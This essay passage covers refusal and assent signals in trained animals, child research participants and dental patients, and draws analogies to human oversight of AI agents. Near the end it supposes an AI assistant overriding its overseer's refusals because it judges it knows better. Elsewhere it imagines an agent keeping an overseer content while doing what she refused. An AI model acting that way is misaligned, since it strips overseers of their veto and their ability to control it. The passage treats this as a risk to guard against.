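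Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the blanket study. The 2019 tests used the same horses. In a newer project called HorseVoice, students in Norway and Sweden are teaching the symbols to their own horses. According to AlphaGalileo's *New research project gives horses a voice*, in 2026 researchers would start systematically asking the trained horses about blankets after exercise. The horses and handlers are new, but the trainer in charge of teaching the method is Turid Buvik, a co-author of the original study, according to NIBIO, the Norwegian institute that leads the project.

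*Assessing equine preference for food versus human contact* (Moss, 2022) provides some support from outside the team. Moss taught eight horses to touch an X for food or an O for a scratch, and all eight preferred food. Most kept choosing it even when each reward required more touches. But she owned the horses, and her study replicated a different experiment.

### How much a refusal or a silence tells the handler

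Even without cueing, a signal will sometimes be wrong. *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses* notes that every detection system sometimes reports a target that is absent and sometimes misses one that is present. For a refusal signal, the hit rate is the share of real objections that the animal signals. The false alarm rate is how often it signals when it has no objection.

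The sunny-day tests allow a rough estimate of both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If all 10 blanketed horses were too hot, the hit rate was 10 out of 10. None of the 12 bare horses asked for a blanket, so there were no false alarms. But these samples are small, and a signal with a true hit rate of only 74% would still produce 10 hits out of 10 about one time in twenty.

To interpret a signal, a handler also needs to know how often the animal objects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a handler begins a procedure 1,000 times and the animal objects 200 times (20%). It signals by mistake in 10% of the other 800 cases. The table compares an animal that signals 90% of its objections with one that signals only half.

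| | Signals 90% of objections | Signals 50% of objections |
|---|---|---|
| Objections it signals | 180 | 100 |
| Signals by mistake | 80 | 80 |
| Refusals that are real objections | 180 of 260 (69%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Objections it doesn't signal | 20 | 100 |
| Silences without an objection | 720 | 720 |
| Silences that hide an objection | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 100 of 820 (12.2%) |

Almost a third of the better signaller's refusals are mistakes. The handler should usually honour its refusals anyway, because honouring a mistaken one causes only a short pause, while overriding real ones can lead the horse to stop signalling.

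Without any signal, the handler would go ahead against an objection 20% of the time. Silence from the good signaller lowers that risk to 2.7%, but silence from the poor one, which leaves half its objections unsignalled, lowers it only to the 12.2% in the last row.

Objections may also be much rarer. If the better signaller objected on 2% of occasions, it would give 18 real refusals and 98 mistaken ones, and a handler might soon stop taking its refusals seriously. An overseer whose AI agent usually proposes good plans could face the same problem, although her error rates would have to be estimated from studies of people approving actions.

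The calculation also assumes that the hit rate stays the same, but it may not. Frightened dogs may freeze, so a trainer who measures the hit rate on calm dogs may overestimate it for frightened ones. A company could measure an overseer's hit rate by giving her some plans that it knows she would reject, much as the researchers overheated horses on purpose. It would need to test her late in the day and under deadline as well as when she is fresh.

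## Rats whose cooperation turned out to be a way of leaving

The horses in the blanket study could decline a session only by giving up their carrots, so their continued answers don't show that they were glad to be asked. Hannah McGee examined a similar problem in rats for her master's thesis at the University of North Texas, *Choice Is Not Enough* (2025). Heidenreich and Pedersen describe her experiment in *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* (2025). The rats performed a trained task and seemed to be doing it for food. McGee then let them get food by doing the task or eating from a free supply, and get away by entering a tunnel or leaving the training platform. The rats reliably chose to get away.

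Pedersen's lecture slides, *Degrees of Freedom* (2025), apparently describe the same experiment. In the slides, the food is peanut butter and the tunnel is a tube where the rat can hide.

The two kinds of alternative rule out different explanations. Rats that disliked only the task could have eaten the free food instead, and rats that merely liked tunnels would have had no reason to step off the platform. Rats might also have left because they had eaten enough, so their hunger matters.

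Heidenreich and Pedersen conclude that the rats had been working to escape all along, not for food. They don't report how many rats took part, how often each one left, or how doing the task had helped a rat get away. Without those details, the result better supports the weaker conclusion that the rats may have worked for food while they had to stay, and left once they could. An employee who resigns on the day she inherits a fortune was likewise working for her wages until then. The escape explanation would be more convincing if the rats kept doing the task when it ended the session but earned no food.

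Even the weaker conclusion is troubling for anyone designing a refusal signal. The rats looked cooperative but would rather have been elsewhere, and the trainer found out only by giving them a way to leave. In *What is Assent?*, Chin took notes on a talk in which McGee raised this problem by asking how we know that an animal is eating the treat because it really wants the treat.

### Goldiamond's degrees of freedom

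McGee's design draws on the psychologist Israel Goldiamond's account of coercion. In *Toward a constructional approach to social problems*, Goldiamond (1974) wrote about people whose behaviour psychologists were trying to change, including prisoners and psychiatric patients. He wanted psychologists to build new behaviour instead of eliminating behaviour that others found troublesome. Animal trainers who follow him call their method constructional.

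*Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between compulsion and coercion. Compulsion makes an alternative impossible, as when someone holds a patient down. Coercion leaves the alternative open but makes it so unattractive that the person no longer wants it, which doesn't require force. A person who gives in to coercion does consent, but the pressure may make her consent invalid.

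Goldiamond's account gives trainers a way to look for this pressure. The trainer first identifies the critical consequence, which is the outcome that keeps the behaviour going. It may be food, company or distance from something frightening. She then counts the ways in which the animal can obtain it, calls that number *n*, and subtracts one:

degrees of freedom = *n* − 1

Novack and colleagues treat freedom and coercion as opposite ends of a spectrum. An animal with only one way to get its food has zero degrees of freedom, and each further way adds one. On this account, participation with zero degrees of freedom is coerced, and a genuine choice needs at least one. A trainer can therefore make an animal freer by teaching it another way to get what it wants.

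This explains how a reward can coerce. If an animal needs food and only one behaviour earns it, the animal will put up with a lot of unpleasantness while doing it, so the person who controls the food doesn't have to threaten the animal.

An alternative counts only if the animal can use it. Heidenreich and Pedersen advise trainers to check that the animal has learned the alternative, can perform it under the present conditions, and gets an equivalent outcome from it. If cooperating earns chicken and the alternative earns stale biscuit, the outcomes are not equivalent.

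### A dog that eats only during the chin rest

Suppose a dog has learned the chin rest as a start button. Its handler feeds it dinner piece by piece, but only while it holds the position and she cleans its ears. If it lifts its chin, she immediately stops both cleaning and feeding.

The dog has only one way to get dinner, so it has zero degrees of freedom, counted as the number of options minus one. The handler obeys the refusal signal every time, but the dog loses food each time it refuses, and the hungrier it is, the longer it is likely to hold still. The position of its chin therefore depends on its appetite as well as on how it feels about having its ears handled.

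Ken Ramirez, who trained the beluga at the Shedd Aquarium, writes in *What Is Choice?* that a trainer who withholds all rewards until the animal offers the chin rest is coercing the chin rest and defeating its purpose.

Now suppose the handler puts a bowl of the same food across the room and lets the dog eat from it freely. If the dog walks to the bowl, the handler learns that it would rather eat without having its ears cleaned. If it stays, hunger alone can't explain why. It may enjoy her company or find the cleaning tolerable, or it may not have noticed the bowl. She should expect more refusals than before, at least at first, because the dog can now refuse and still eat.

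An overseer can be in the hungry dog's position. If approving an AI agent's plan is her only way to finish her work by Friday, her employer can learn little about the plan from her approval. She would be freer to turn it down if a colleague could do the job by the same deadline.

Heidenreich describes a case much like the dog with the bowl. A female giraffe in a private collection in Texas disliked being touched, and her caregivers wanted her to bring her head to a person's hand so they could later give her medical care. They placed feeders around her habitat with the same grain the caregiver offered. She rarely used them during training, and she usually left for one because the male giraffe had come too close. She was also more likely to leave when caregivers reached out to touch her than when they kept their hand still and let her move towards it. The caregivers used this information to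 change the training. She quickly learned to touch the hand, and she kicked less than before.

With only one giraffe and no comparison, it is hard to know how much the feeders contributed. Still, the case shows what a trainer can learn when an animal can refuse without losing much. If the giraffe had lost her grain by leaving, she might have put up with the reaching hand, and the caregivers might not have learned that it bothered her.

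An animal can have degrees of freedom without being free to refuse. Trainers at the Audubon Zoo in New Orleans taught a jaguar a cue that let it choose which part of its body to present for an injection. Heidenreich and Pedersen count this as a degree of freedom, and it may spare the jaguar a needle in a sore hip, but every option they describe ends in an injection. The table compares this case with the others and with Baika, an animal in Pedersen's slides that can earn fish in three ways.

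| Animal | Ways to get the food | Degrees of freedom | Can it skip the procedure and still eat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that eats only during the chin rest | Chin rest | 0 | No |
| Dog with a bowl as well | Chin rest, bowl | 1 | Yes |
| Giraffe with feeders | Going to the hand, feeders | At least 1 | Yes |
| Baika | Opening its mouth, touching a target, looking at the trainer | 2 | Yes, by touching the target or looking at the trainer |
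| Jaguar choosing an injection site | Presenting one of several body parts | At least 1 | No such option described |

For a refusal signal, the last column matters more than the number of options. An overseer who may choose among three versions of a plan can't refuse the plan unless she may also choose to do without it.

### Why a willing animal may not be willing

Heidenreich and Pedersen conclude that how a behaviour looks is not enough to show whether an animal is cooperating or coerced. Pedersen's slides give a second example, a pigeon in a laboratory box that seemed to want electric shocks. It stopped seeking them as soon as it got an alternative, presumably because accepting the shocks had been its only way to get something else.

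A careful handler may still spot the fear in a dog that has frozen on its mat. But a hungry dog working for its dinner may be relaxed, quick and eager. The absence of warning signs is therefore weak evidence that a dog agrees, and the handler also has to look at what alternatives it has.

Constructional trainers don't always follow this principle. At the Audubon Zoo, gorillas left the area whenever staff tried to close a door. For several months the staff offered food while gradually moving the door, with limited success. They then decided that the gorillas wanted to keep the door open, so if a gorilla stayed in place, the caregiver briefly touched the door handle and returned the door to its open position. Within one session the gorilla learned that it could keep the door open by staying calm. Soon afterwards, the staff closed the door while it sat there.

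Heidenreich and Pedersen call this genuine assent. But the gorilla had objected to the door closing, and the door eventually closed. Its calm posture can't show whether it had stopped objecting or had only stopped leaving. They don't report whether the gorilla could have had the door reopened by getting up after it shut, which would help distinguish the two.

### What scientists mean by "voluntary"

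Many researchers describe their animals as volunteers. Palmer, Greenhough and colleagues examined this language in *What Do Scientists Mean When They Talk About Research Animals “Volunteering”?* (2023). They reviewed 55 relevant publications from 2018 and 83 more found by following references and searching for related terms, a sample that wasn't meant to be representative. They found nine common uses, ranging from muscle movements to running on a wheel, and authors rarely explained which meaning they intended. Often "voluntary" meant only that nobody had physically forced the animal.

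Laboratory monkeys are the most disputed case. In 2013, a working group on primate use in British neuroscience, chaired by John Pickard, reported that research staff thought the monkeys might look forward to their experimental tasks. Animal protection groups replied that laboratories kept the monkeys hungry or thirsty to make them work, and called it a "preposterous misinterpretation" to read desperate thirst as willingness. A government advisory committee suggested that the monkeys might be performing out of habit after years of the same tasks.

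A monkey that can drink only by working doesn't necessarily dislike the task, and the staff may have been right about some of the monkeys. They could have checked by giving the monkeys water elsewhere and seeing whether they still came to work.

Dairy farmers use the same word about milking robots, which cows can enter on their own. Some farms have a one-way layout in which a cow must pass through the robot to reach food and water, so she can choose only when to enter. Farmers may also breed cows to suit the robots, much as laboratories breed mice to run more on wheels. Breeding raises a problem that counting options can't solve, because people have shaped what the animal wants before it makes any choice.

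Another of Palmer and colleagues' examples shows that the counting can be hard, because the formula gives an answer only after somebody has decided what the animal wants. In one experiment, mice crossed a mildly electrified grid to reach a more interesting cage. The researchers called this "entirely voluntary" because the first cage already had food, water and nesting material. A mouse could have stayed there and still eaten, whereas the monkey had to work to drink, even though a monkey sitting quietly in a chair looks more willing than a mouse crossing an electric grid. The mouse is free if the critical consequence is food, but it has zero degrees of freedom if the critical consequence is the more interesting cage, since there is only one way to get there.

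### How good the evidence is

Much of the constructional literature consists of theses and case reports by people who use the method. Heidenreich and Pedersen list seven works as research evidence: five master's theses, including McGee's, and two journal articles, on shelter dogs and petting-zoo sheep. By their descriptions, only McGee's thesis tests whether adding alternatives reveals coercion. The others mainly concern reducing fear or aggression or making routine care easier.

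The University of North Texas produced much of this research. ORCA, the university's animal-training research group, lists 35 theses and 10 journal articles up to 2022. Four of the theses have "constructional" in their titles, and one of those projects also has a journal article on the list. A thesis can contain a careful experiment, but fewer outside researchers are likely to have checked it.

The zoo evidence is weaker. Heidenreich and Pedersen describe 14 cases, at least 12 of which they attribute to their own articles and talks. In one case, a tiger that had growled at a particular caregiver began to greet him with a friendly snort after eight sessions totalling 42 minutes. None of the cases had a control group. Heidenreich and Pedersen acknowledge that they chose documented successes and may have missed failures, and that their review can't establish causes. Heidenreich also works for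 Animal Training Fundamentals, which offers courses in the method.

Two monkey studies that Palmer and colleagues discuss offer some support for Goldiamond's account. In the first, researchers gave rhesus macaques free access to a puzzle apparatus and rewarded correct answers with food. They did not deprive any of the monkeys of food. All the monkeys housed in a laboratory took part, but only 51% of the non-infant monkeys living free-range at a field station did. Goldiamond's account predicts this difference if the free-ranging monkeys had better alternatives. But they may also have had more trouble reaching the apparatus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having alternatives.

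The second study, which was closer to McGee's design, let rhesus macaques choose between a cognitive task and free food. They chose the free food more often, but their preference changed when the free food came with 30 minutes without access to any tasks. The monkeys apparently valued the tasks for more than the food they earned. Offering an alternative can therefore show that an animal likes its work, as well as that it would rather leave.

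### Can an offer coerce?

Some behaviour analysts reject the idea that rewards coerce. The Pet Professional Guild's *Are Free Shaped Dogs Better Problem Solvers* quotes Murray Sidman, who wrote in 1989 that coercion means acting under duress or threat and that "control by positive reinforcement is non-coercive." On his view, the dog with one way to earn its dinner is responding to a reward and is not being coerced.

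Philosophers disagree about a similar question in people. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* discusses offering prisoners drug treatment in return for a shorter sentence. The offer seems only to add an option, since a prisoner who declines serves the normal term. But the paper also cites William Green, who argues that sex offenders offered chemical castration on similar terms can't choose freely, because losing one's liberty is so great a deprivation.

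It seems to matter what happens to an animal that refuses, and who made the consequences so bad. If a dog gets its normal dinner whatever it does, and the handler offers liver treats for the chin rest, refusing leaves the dog no worse off than if she had never asked. If she withholds its dinner to make it hungry enough to cooperate, she is making it earn back something she took away. Sidman's view is plausible in the first case but much less so in the second.

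Counting alone misses this difference, because the liver treats can also be earned in only one way. Counting also implies that a dog with a single food bowl has zero degrees of freedom every time it eats. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (2026) gives a better definition, in which an animal is coerced when it has only one way to reach a critical consequence and that way is a burden. Walking to a bowl is almost no burden to a dog, whereas having its ears cleaned may be a considerable one.

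A broader objection is that no choice is free of constraint. Eduardo Fernandez and Andy Lattal, who edited a 2024 issue of the journal Operants on choice, point out that the available options are always a subset of all possible ones. They also find "genuine" choice hard to define in a measurable way. Ramirez goes further and suggests that animals may never have true choice, since what they choose depends on what trainers have rewarded. Palmer and colleagues accept that purely voluntary participation may be unattainable for people as well as animals, but still think researchers should try to come closer to it. That seems right, because a caged monkey with a water bottle is freer than a caged monkey that is thirsty.

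Another reply is that some contact with unpleasant things is necessary, since animals need injections and health checks. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* argues that avoiding all such contact is neither possible nor desirable in most care, and recommends giving the animal more than one way to get relief. Pedersen did this with rabbits at Copenhagen Zoo that fled from a microchip reader. A caregiver showed them the reader from far enough away that they stayed calm, then took it away, so a rabbit could get rid of it by staying calm or by running off. She gradually brought the reader closer until the rabbits approached it and she could begin to reward them with food.

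Even a heavily constrained choice may be better than restraint. A dog that has to earn its dinner can still pause the ear cleaning, which a dog held by the collar can't do. A cow that must pass through the robot can go when she likes instead of when the farmer fetches her. These are good reasons to prefer the chin rest and the robot, but they don't make the animal's cooperation evidence of agreement. A farmer may be right that his cows are better off with the robot and still not know whether they would enter it if they could get hay without passing through it.

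## Children and animals in research: agreement, silence and refusal

A doctor who wants to enrol an eight-year-old in a drug trial usually has to ask both the child and her parents to agree, whereas a farmer can use a milking robot without asking for the cows' agreement. The child is too young to consent, so the rules for medical research have to define what counts as her agreement, what her silence means and who may overrule her refusal.

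### Three rules on a child's refusal

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1983) calls parents' agreement to their child's participation in research "permission" and the child's own agreement "assent". A mere failure to object doesn't count as assent, so assent works as a start signal. The definitions don't include dissent. They don't need to where the rules require assent, because a child who says no has not assented.

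But the rules don't always require it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020) leave the decision to an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. The board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and it can decide for a whole study or child by child. It may do without assent if

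- the children's capability is so limited that researchers cannot reasonably consult them;
- the research holds out a direct benefit that is important to the children's health or well-being and available only in the research;
- the circumstances are ones in which researchers could also do without an adult's consent.

The second ground is the direct-benefit exception. It does not depend on how much the child understands, so a board could apply it to a fifteen-year-old who fully understands the study.

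The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last amended in October 2024, has no such exception in its paragraph on assent. If someone who cannot consent is able to assent, the researcher "must seek that assent" as well as the consent of a legal representative. The next sentence uses slightly weaker wording for the person's dissent, which "should be respected". Because the paragraph is about people who can assent, a literal reader may conclude that nobody else's dissent counts.

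The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, which governs clinical trials of medicines, requires the investigator to respect a minor's "explicit wish" to refuse or withdraw at any time, provided that the minor can form an opinion and assess the information. The directive it replaced required investigators only to consider that wish. The European Medicines Agency sums up the condition as "lack of dissent". Investigators must involve the child in the consent process, but her silence doesn't prevent her enrolment if her representative has agreed, unless national law also requires her assent.

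| | Code of Federal Regulations | World Medical Association | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers need from the child | Affirmative agreement, if the board requires it | Assent, if the child can give it | No explicit refusal |
| A child who says nothing | Has not assented | No specific rule | Can take part, unless national law requires assent |
| Whose refusal counts | Children whose assent the board requires | On a literal reading, children able to assent | Minors able to form an opinion and assess the information |
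| Exception for direct benefit | Yes | None in the paragraph on assent | None |

Suppose a nine-year-old refuses a trial that offers the only promising drug for her cancer. In the United States, the board may have decided that the trial can go ahead without her assent, however well she understands it. In the EU, her refusal is binding if she can assess the information. But somebody has to judge whether she can, and a child who only screams at the needle may not qualify. The EU regulation still protects that child by requiring the trial's protocol to define a limit on distress and researchers to monitor it constantly.

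The EU also lets silence count as consent in one kind of trial, where researchers assign whole groups of people to different medicines. Researchers must tell participants beforehand that they can refuse without detriment. The medicines must already be approved for the use in question, and participants can receive no intervention beyond standard treatment. Simmons's conditions for tacit consent were mostly about how easy it is to object. The EU also limits what silence can authorise, and a similar limit would be sensible wherever an AI agent goes ahead unless its overseer objects.

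The regulation has nearly the same rule on refusal for adults who have lost the capacity to consent, for example through dementia, as for minors. A representative can enrol these adults only if they didn't refuse while still competent. If an emergency leaves no time to ask anyone, the investigator must certify that he knows of no objection the patient expressed earlier. An overseer could likewise rule out whole kinds of action while she still understands them.

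### Do children believe that they may stop?

*Children's Capacity to Consent to Participation in Psychological Research* (Abramovitch, Freedman and colleagues, 1991) reports a series of studies with children aged 5 to 12 (163 participants, according to *Child's assent in research*). Most of the children appeared to know that they could stop, but the younger ones were not clear how. Many children of all ages thought something bad would happen if they asked to stop. Researchers obtain parents' permission to protect children, but here it seemed to put more pressure on them to agree and to keep going.

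A later review, the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004), cites the same work as finding that few of the children believed they had a right to withdraw, which conflicts with the researchers' own summary. Perhaps the reviewers were thinking of children who knew they could stop but expected trouble if they did, since the right to withdraw is of little use to those children.

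Abramovitch, Freedman and colleagues (1995), in *Children's capacity to agree to psychological research*, tested different reassurances with children aged 7 to 12. In several studies, parents said they wouldn't be upset if the child refused, but this didn't affect whether the child agreed. In others, the experimenter said she wouldn't be upset if the child stopped, and children became much more likely to stop.

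The likely explanation is that some children who kept going without this reassurance already wanted to stop. But a child might also take the remark as a hint that the experimenter would like her to leave. Experimenters could test this by making the same remark during a boring task and during a game the child enjoys. Children who hear a hint should stop both sooner, while those who hear permission should mainly stop the boring task sooner. The effects of the parents' and experimenter's remarks are also harder to compare than they seem, because the parents' remark was about agreeing at the start and the experimenter's was about stopping later.

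Other studies in the Institute of Medicine's review differ on how well children understand that they can withdraw. Hurley and Underwood found that nearly all second, fourth and sixth graders answered correctly when asked what would happen if they wanted to stop. Ondrusek and colleagues studied 18 children and adolescents in nutrition research and found that those under 10 had little idea that they could withdraw. Even the older ones thought their parents wouldn't like it if they did. Bruzzese and Fisher gave some pupils and college students a short lesson on the rights of research participants and others a lesson on another topic. At every age, those who had the rights lesson understood their rights better, although the study doesn't show that they would have used those rights.

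Adults don't always tell children about the right to withdraw. *Emerging issues in paediatric health research consent forms in Canada* found that 65% of the forms sampled mentioned that the child might be able to withdraw. Other forms, including one for a vaccine study that enrolled participants up to age 18, addressed only the parents.

### Reading a refusal from behaviour

A young child who wants to leave a study may not say so. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Dissent Procedures* include a template for children under 7, in which staff watch for crying, whining, tantrums or refusal to cooperate. If they see any of these, they pause for 5 to 10 minutes, then stop for the day if the child is still upset. In a trial of tablet games with children aged 4 to 6, *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, the researchers also treated walking away and persistent disengagement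 as reasons to stop.

A refusal can also be as quiet as an unhelpful answer. *Exploring Children's Engagement in Monitoring Indoor Air Quality* describes a study that 11 children joined. When a child answered "I do not know" to most of the interview questions, the researchers explained that they could leave at any time. Four children, all aged 6, withdrew within the first few weeks, two after one interview and two after three. The study was tiny, but the researchers treated an unhelpful answer as a possible objection and checked. The silent owners in the Vienna trial did not do the same for their dogs.

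Stopping "for the day" leaves open whether researchers may ask again tomorrow. The Institute of Medicine thinks it can be reasonable to ask a young child again after a refusal, if the parents agree, because tiredness and irritability affect young children's decisions. But repeated asking favours whoever is asking, because the study can start as soon as the child says yes once. If she has a 20% chance of saying yes each time, regardless of her earlier answers, the chance that she agrees at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The bias is smaller if she can withdraw at any later session, and smaller still if the researchers also fix the number of attempts in advance.

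### Can an animal dissent?

If a crying toddler can dissent from a study without understanding it, it seems a struggling monkey can too. In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, Holly Kantin and David Wendler (2015) point out that the rules for animal research aim to minimise harm and don't cover assent or dissent. They distinguish two kinds of reason for respecting an individual's preference about taking part. Welfare-based reasons rest on the fact that resistance is a sign of distress and overriding it may cause more. Agency-based reasons rest on the individual's standing to direct its own life. Kantin and Wendler argue that welfare-based reasons require researchers to consider the dissent of every animal they use, and sometimes to respect it. They also find grounds for thinking that agency-based reasons apply to chimpanzees.

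If a chimpanzee pulls its arm away from a needle and the researcher sedates it, the welfare-based reason to honour the refusal largely disappears because sedation removes the distress, but the agency-based reason remains. An overseer needs an AI agent to honour her refusals for the agency-based reason, because the agent could satisfy the welfare-based one by keeping her calm and contented while doing what she had refused.

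In *Can a Chimp Say "No"?*, Andrew Fenton (2014) uses concepts from research on children to argue that a chimpanzee's dissent from harmful experiments has moral weight. Richard Healey and Angie Pepper (2021) look beyond research in *Interspecies Justice* and argue that animals sometimes have a right to self-determination but cannot exercise it by consenting. They say an animal can instead affect what people may do to it by giving or withholding assent.

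The Institute of Medicine holds that a child's dissent should override the parents' agreement when a study offers the child no direct benefit. Most laboratory experiments offer the animal no benefit, so the same rule would let a large share of laboratory animals refuse. That demanding result may be a reason to reject the comparison with children, but rejecting it requires a relevant difference. One possible difference is that researchers respect a child's dissent because she is growing into an adult who can decide for herself, and a monkey is not. But that reason doesn't apply to an adult with advanced dementia either, and few people would conclude that researchers may ignore her when she pushes them away.

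An animal's dissent is easy to misread, and it can concern only what the animal notices, such as the needle, not a tumour it will develop in three months.

### When protest stops

An animal that doesn't resist may have found that resistance achieves nothing. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in a harness. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received matching shocks but could do nothing to end them, and a third group of eight received none. A day later, the researchers gave each dog ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to end the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine of the ten trials. So did one of the unshocked dogs, but none of the dogs that had been able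 to end the shocks.

Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference between them came from control over the shocks, not from pain. Someone who watched only the second day would have seen dogs staying put and might have concluded that the shocks didn't bother them much.

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded from later work on the brain that they had the explanation backwards. Passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and the animal has to learn that it has control. This makes silence harder to interpret, because an animal may be silent without having protested and failed, if it has never had a protest that worked. In a more hopeful result from the 1967 paper, dogs that had learned to escape before receiving uncontrollable shocks went on escaping afterwards.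 Whoever holds a refusal signal should therefore probably practise using it successfully before anything important depends on it. That is an extrapolation from severe electric shocks to much milder situations, although the cooperative-care trainers reached the same advice in a different way.

An animal can become so passive that the handler learns nothing from its silence. With the invented numbers used for the horses, an animal objects on 200 of 1,000 occasions and signals by mistake on 10% of the other 800. If it also signals only 10% of its real objections, it is silent on 180 occasions when it objects and on 720 when it doesn't. It therefore objects on 180 of the 900 occasions when it is silent, or 20%, which is the same as its rate of objection across all 1,000 occasions.

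### Overruling a refusal for someone's own good

The direct-benefit exception exists because honouring some refusals would be disastrous. A six-year-old with leukaemia who objects to an injection may not understand that refusing it means giving up her best chance of survival. The researcher Yoram Unguru, quoted in Relias Media's *Explain research, give kids greater role*, thinks that a parent may sometimes enrol a child against her wishes, but he wants adults to listen to her in every case.

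The exception depends on someone judging the benefit correctly, and people who run or join trials tend to be optimistic. The Institute of Medicine describes a common mistake, the therapeutic misconception, in which participants believe that the purpose of a study is to treat them. It also cites a review by Peppercorn and colleagues that found too little evidence to conclude that cancer patients do better in trials than outside them. The results for children were more favourable, but the data were poor.

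A good overall record doesn't show that the stronger party is usually right when the weaker one refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors recommend trials to 1,000 children and are right about 900 of them. The children refuse 50 of the 900 good trials and 30 of the 100 bad ones. The doctors are right 90% of the time overall, but in only 50 of the 80 cases where a child refuses, or 63%. If the children had refused at random, that figure would have been about 90%. So if weaker parties refuse bad proposals more often than good ones, the stronger party is less reliable in disputes than its overall record suggests, and an exception that lets it override refusals applies only in disputes.

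The exception may also affect children who haven't refused anything. Olechnowicz and colleagues, whose work the Institute of Medicine describes, studied 85 meetings at which doctors discussed cancer trials with families. The rules did not require the child's assent for these trials. Of the 34 meetings that concerned a child over 7, the child attended only 14, and most of those who came said very little. Parents and doctors may have had good reasons for leaving a sick child out, but when adults don't need a child's assent, they have less reason to ask for it and may never learn that she objects.

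Gravely ill children may hide their objections even when someone asks. Bluebond-Langner and colleagues found that these children sometimes keep their fears and wishes to themselves to spare their parents. One child said of joining a trial, "What choice is there? It is this or nothing." In Goldiamond's terms, that child had zero degrees of freedom, even if every adult would have accepted a refusal.

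In paediatric research, the exception has limits that come from outside the relationship between doctor and child. The review board decides whether it applies before anyone knows which children will refuse, and parents normally still have to give permission. The benefit must also be important and unavailable elsewhere. Many studies fail that test because they exist to produce knowledge for future patients, so an investigator who admits that such a study won't help a child cannot overrule the child's refusal for the child's own good.

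Those limits would restrain an AI assistant much less, because nearly everything it proposes is meant to help the person it serves. If it were sure that it knew better, it could invoke the exception almost every time she refused. For her to keep her veto, someone other than the assistant would have to decide in advance on a short list of cases in which the veto doesn't apply.

The US rules add a safeguard for children in state care. If a study carries more than minimal risk and offers them no direct benefit, the board must appoint an advocate for each child, in addition to any guardian. The advocate must act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part, and must have no other connection with the research or the people running it.

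## Dental patients who signal the dentist to stop

A dental patient usually can't say she wants the dentist to stop, because the dentist is working in her mouth. She also can't see the tooth or judge how the work is going, and only the dentist can stop the drill. An overseer is in much the same position when her AI agent is halfway through a job she doesn't understand.

A patient who wants a break usually signals by raising a hand. Rodd, Timms and colleagues (2019), in *'Message to Dentist'*, describe 105 anxious children at a general practice and a hospital clinic in England. Every child agreed a stop signal with the dentist, and both signed a form recording it. Nearly all the children chose to lift or wave a hand, but some preferred to click their fingers or shake their feet. Children seem to like stop signals. When Davies asked 62 schoolchildren aged 9 to 11 to rate dentists' techniques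 for managing behaviour, they rated stop signals the most acceptable.

A raised hand works only if the dentist sees it, so Dental Fear Central's *Stop Signals* advises patients to ask which arm is in the dentist's field of vision. A dentist who wears magnifying loupes or uses a microscope may miss a slight movement of either arm, so Dental Fear Central's *Technology and Gadgets* suggests audible signals, such as a wireless doorbell or a £1 dog-training clicker. The patient can also rest a hand on the dental nurse's wrist and squeeze it, but then the nurse has to notice the signal and speak up, which the dogs' owners in the Vienna trial mostly failed to do.

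The Dental Button let a patient stop the drill without relying on the dentist to notice a signal. She held a switch that cut the drill's power, and the drill stayed off until she gave the okay and the dentist reset it. The switch controlled only powered instruments, so it couldn't stop a needle or forceps. According to Dental Fear Central's *The Dental Button*, the device cost around £1,000, only a handful of British dentists had one, and it no longer seems to be on sale.

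### A say over when treatment begins

Some dentists also let the patient decide when each step starts. CQC's *Dental mythbuster 23*, guidance from England's care regulator, requires dentists to obtain permission before and during treatment. *Improving Clinical Practice*, a review of dental fear among people who have experienced sexual violence, found several studies that recommend asking for consent before every step. Even for a step as small as lying back, the dentist Mike Gow, quoted in Dental Fear Central's *Feeling Powerless (Loss of Control)*, suggests that the patient stay sitting up while the chair reclines behind her and lie back when she is ready.

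The dentist and patient can also agree how long a step will last. One dentist tells patients to count silently to 10, after which he stops, then to 20, and so on. *Seeing the person before the teeth*, an evaluation of a Norwegian service for people with dental anxiety, gives the example of holding an injection needle inside the patient's mouth for 15 seconds. Patients said that knowing the exact time and having an agreed stop sign helped them feel in control. A time limit also means that the patient doesn't have to object to make the dentist stop. He can carry on for 15 seconds if she is silent, but after that he needs a new agreement.

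Promising to stop on request doesn't always persuade a patient to try a treatment. The University of Sheffield describes a boy called Leo who was afraid of sedation gas. His dentist told him that next time he could just hold the mask, and that the gas would be turned off straight away if he felt he wasn't in control. At the next visit he still didn't want to try it.

### Patients who want to stop but don't signal

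Many patients find it almost impossible to give a stop signal, according to Dental Fear Central. Some freeze, which is especially common among people with a history of abuse. Others see the dentist as an authority figure or don't want to be a nuisance. In *Experiences of Dental Care and Dental Anxiety in Adults with Autism*, autistic adults were more likely than a comparison group to feel they couldn't stop for a rest (average scores of 2.3 versus 1.4) and to expect the dentist to be reluctant to stop if they indicated pain (1.8 versus 1.1).

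Dentists can make signalling easier by rehearsing it. One patient says her dentist lifts her hand when he explains the signal, which convinces her that he wants her to use it. Lincoln Hirst, a dentist who installed the Dental Button, tells his patients he won't be annoyed if they press it. Children in psychological research became much more likely to stop when the experimenter gave them a similar reassurance. But Hirst also tells patients he doesn't expect them to need the button, and a polite patient might take that as a hint not to press it.

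A coping signal may work better for patients who freeze. The dentist checks on the patient from time to time, and the patient gives a thumbs up if she is all right. If she doesn't respond, something may be wrong, though she may just have fallen asleep. Unlike a stop signal, this protects a patient who can't move. It does less for a patient who is too polite to complain, because she may put her thumb up anyway.

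### The Grasp study

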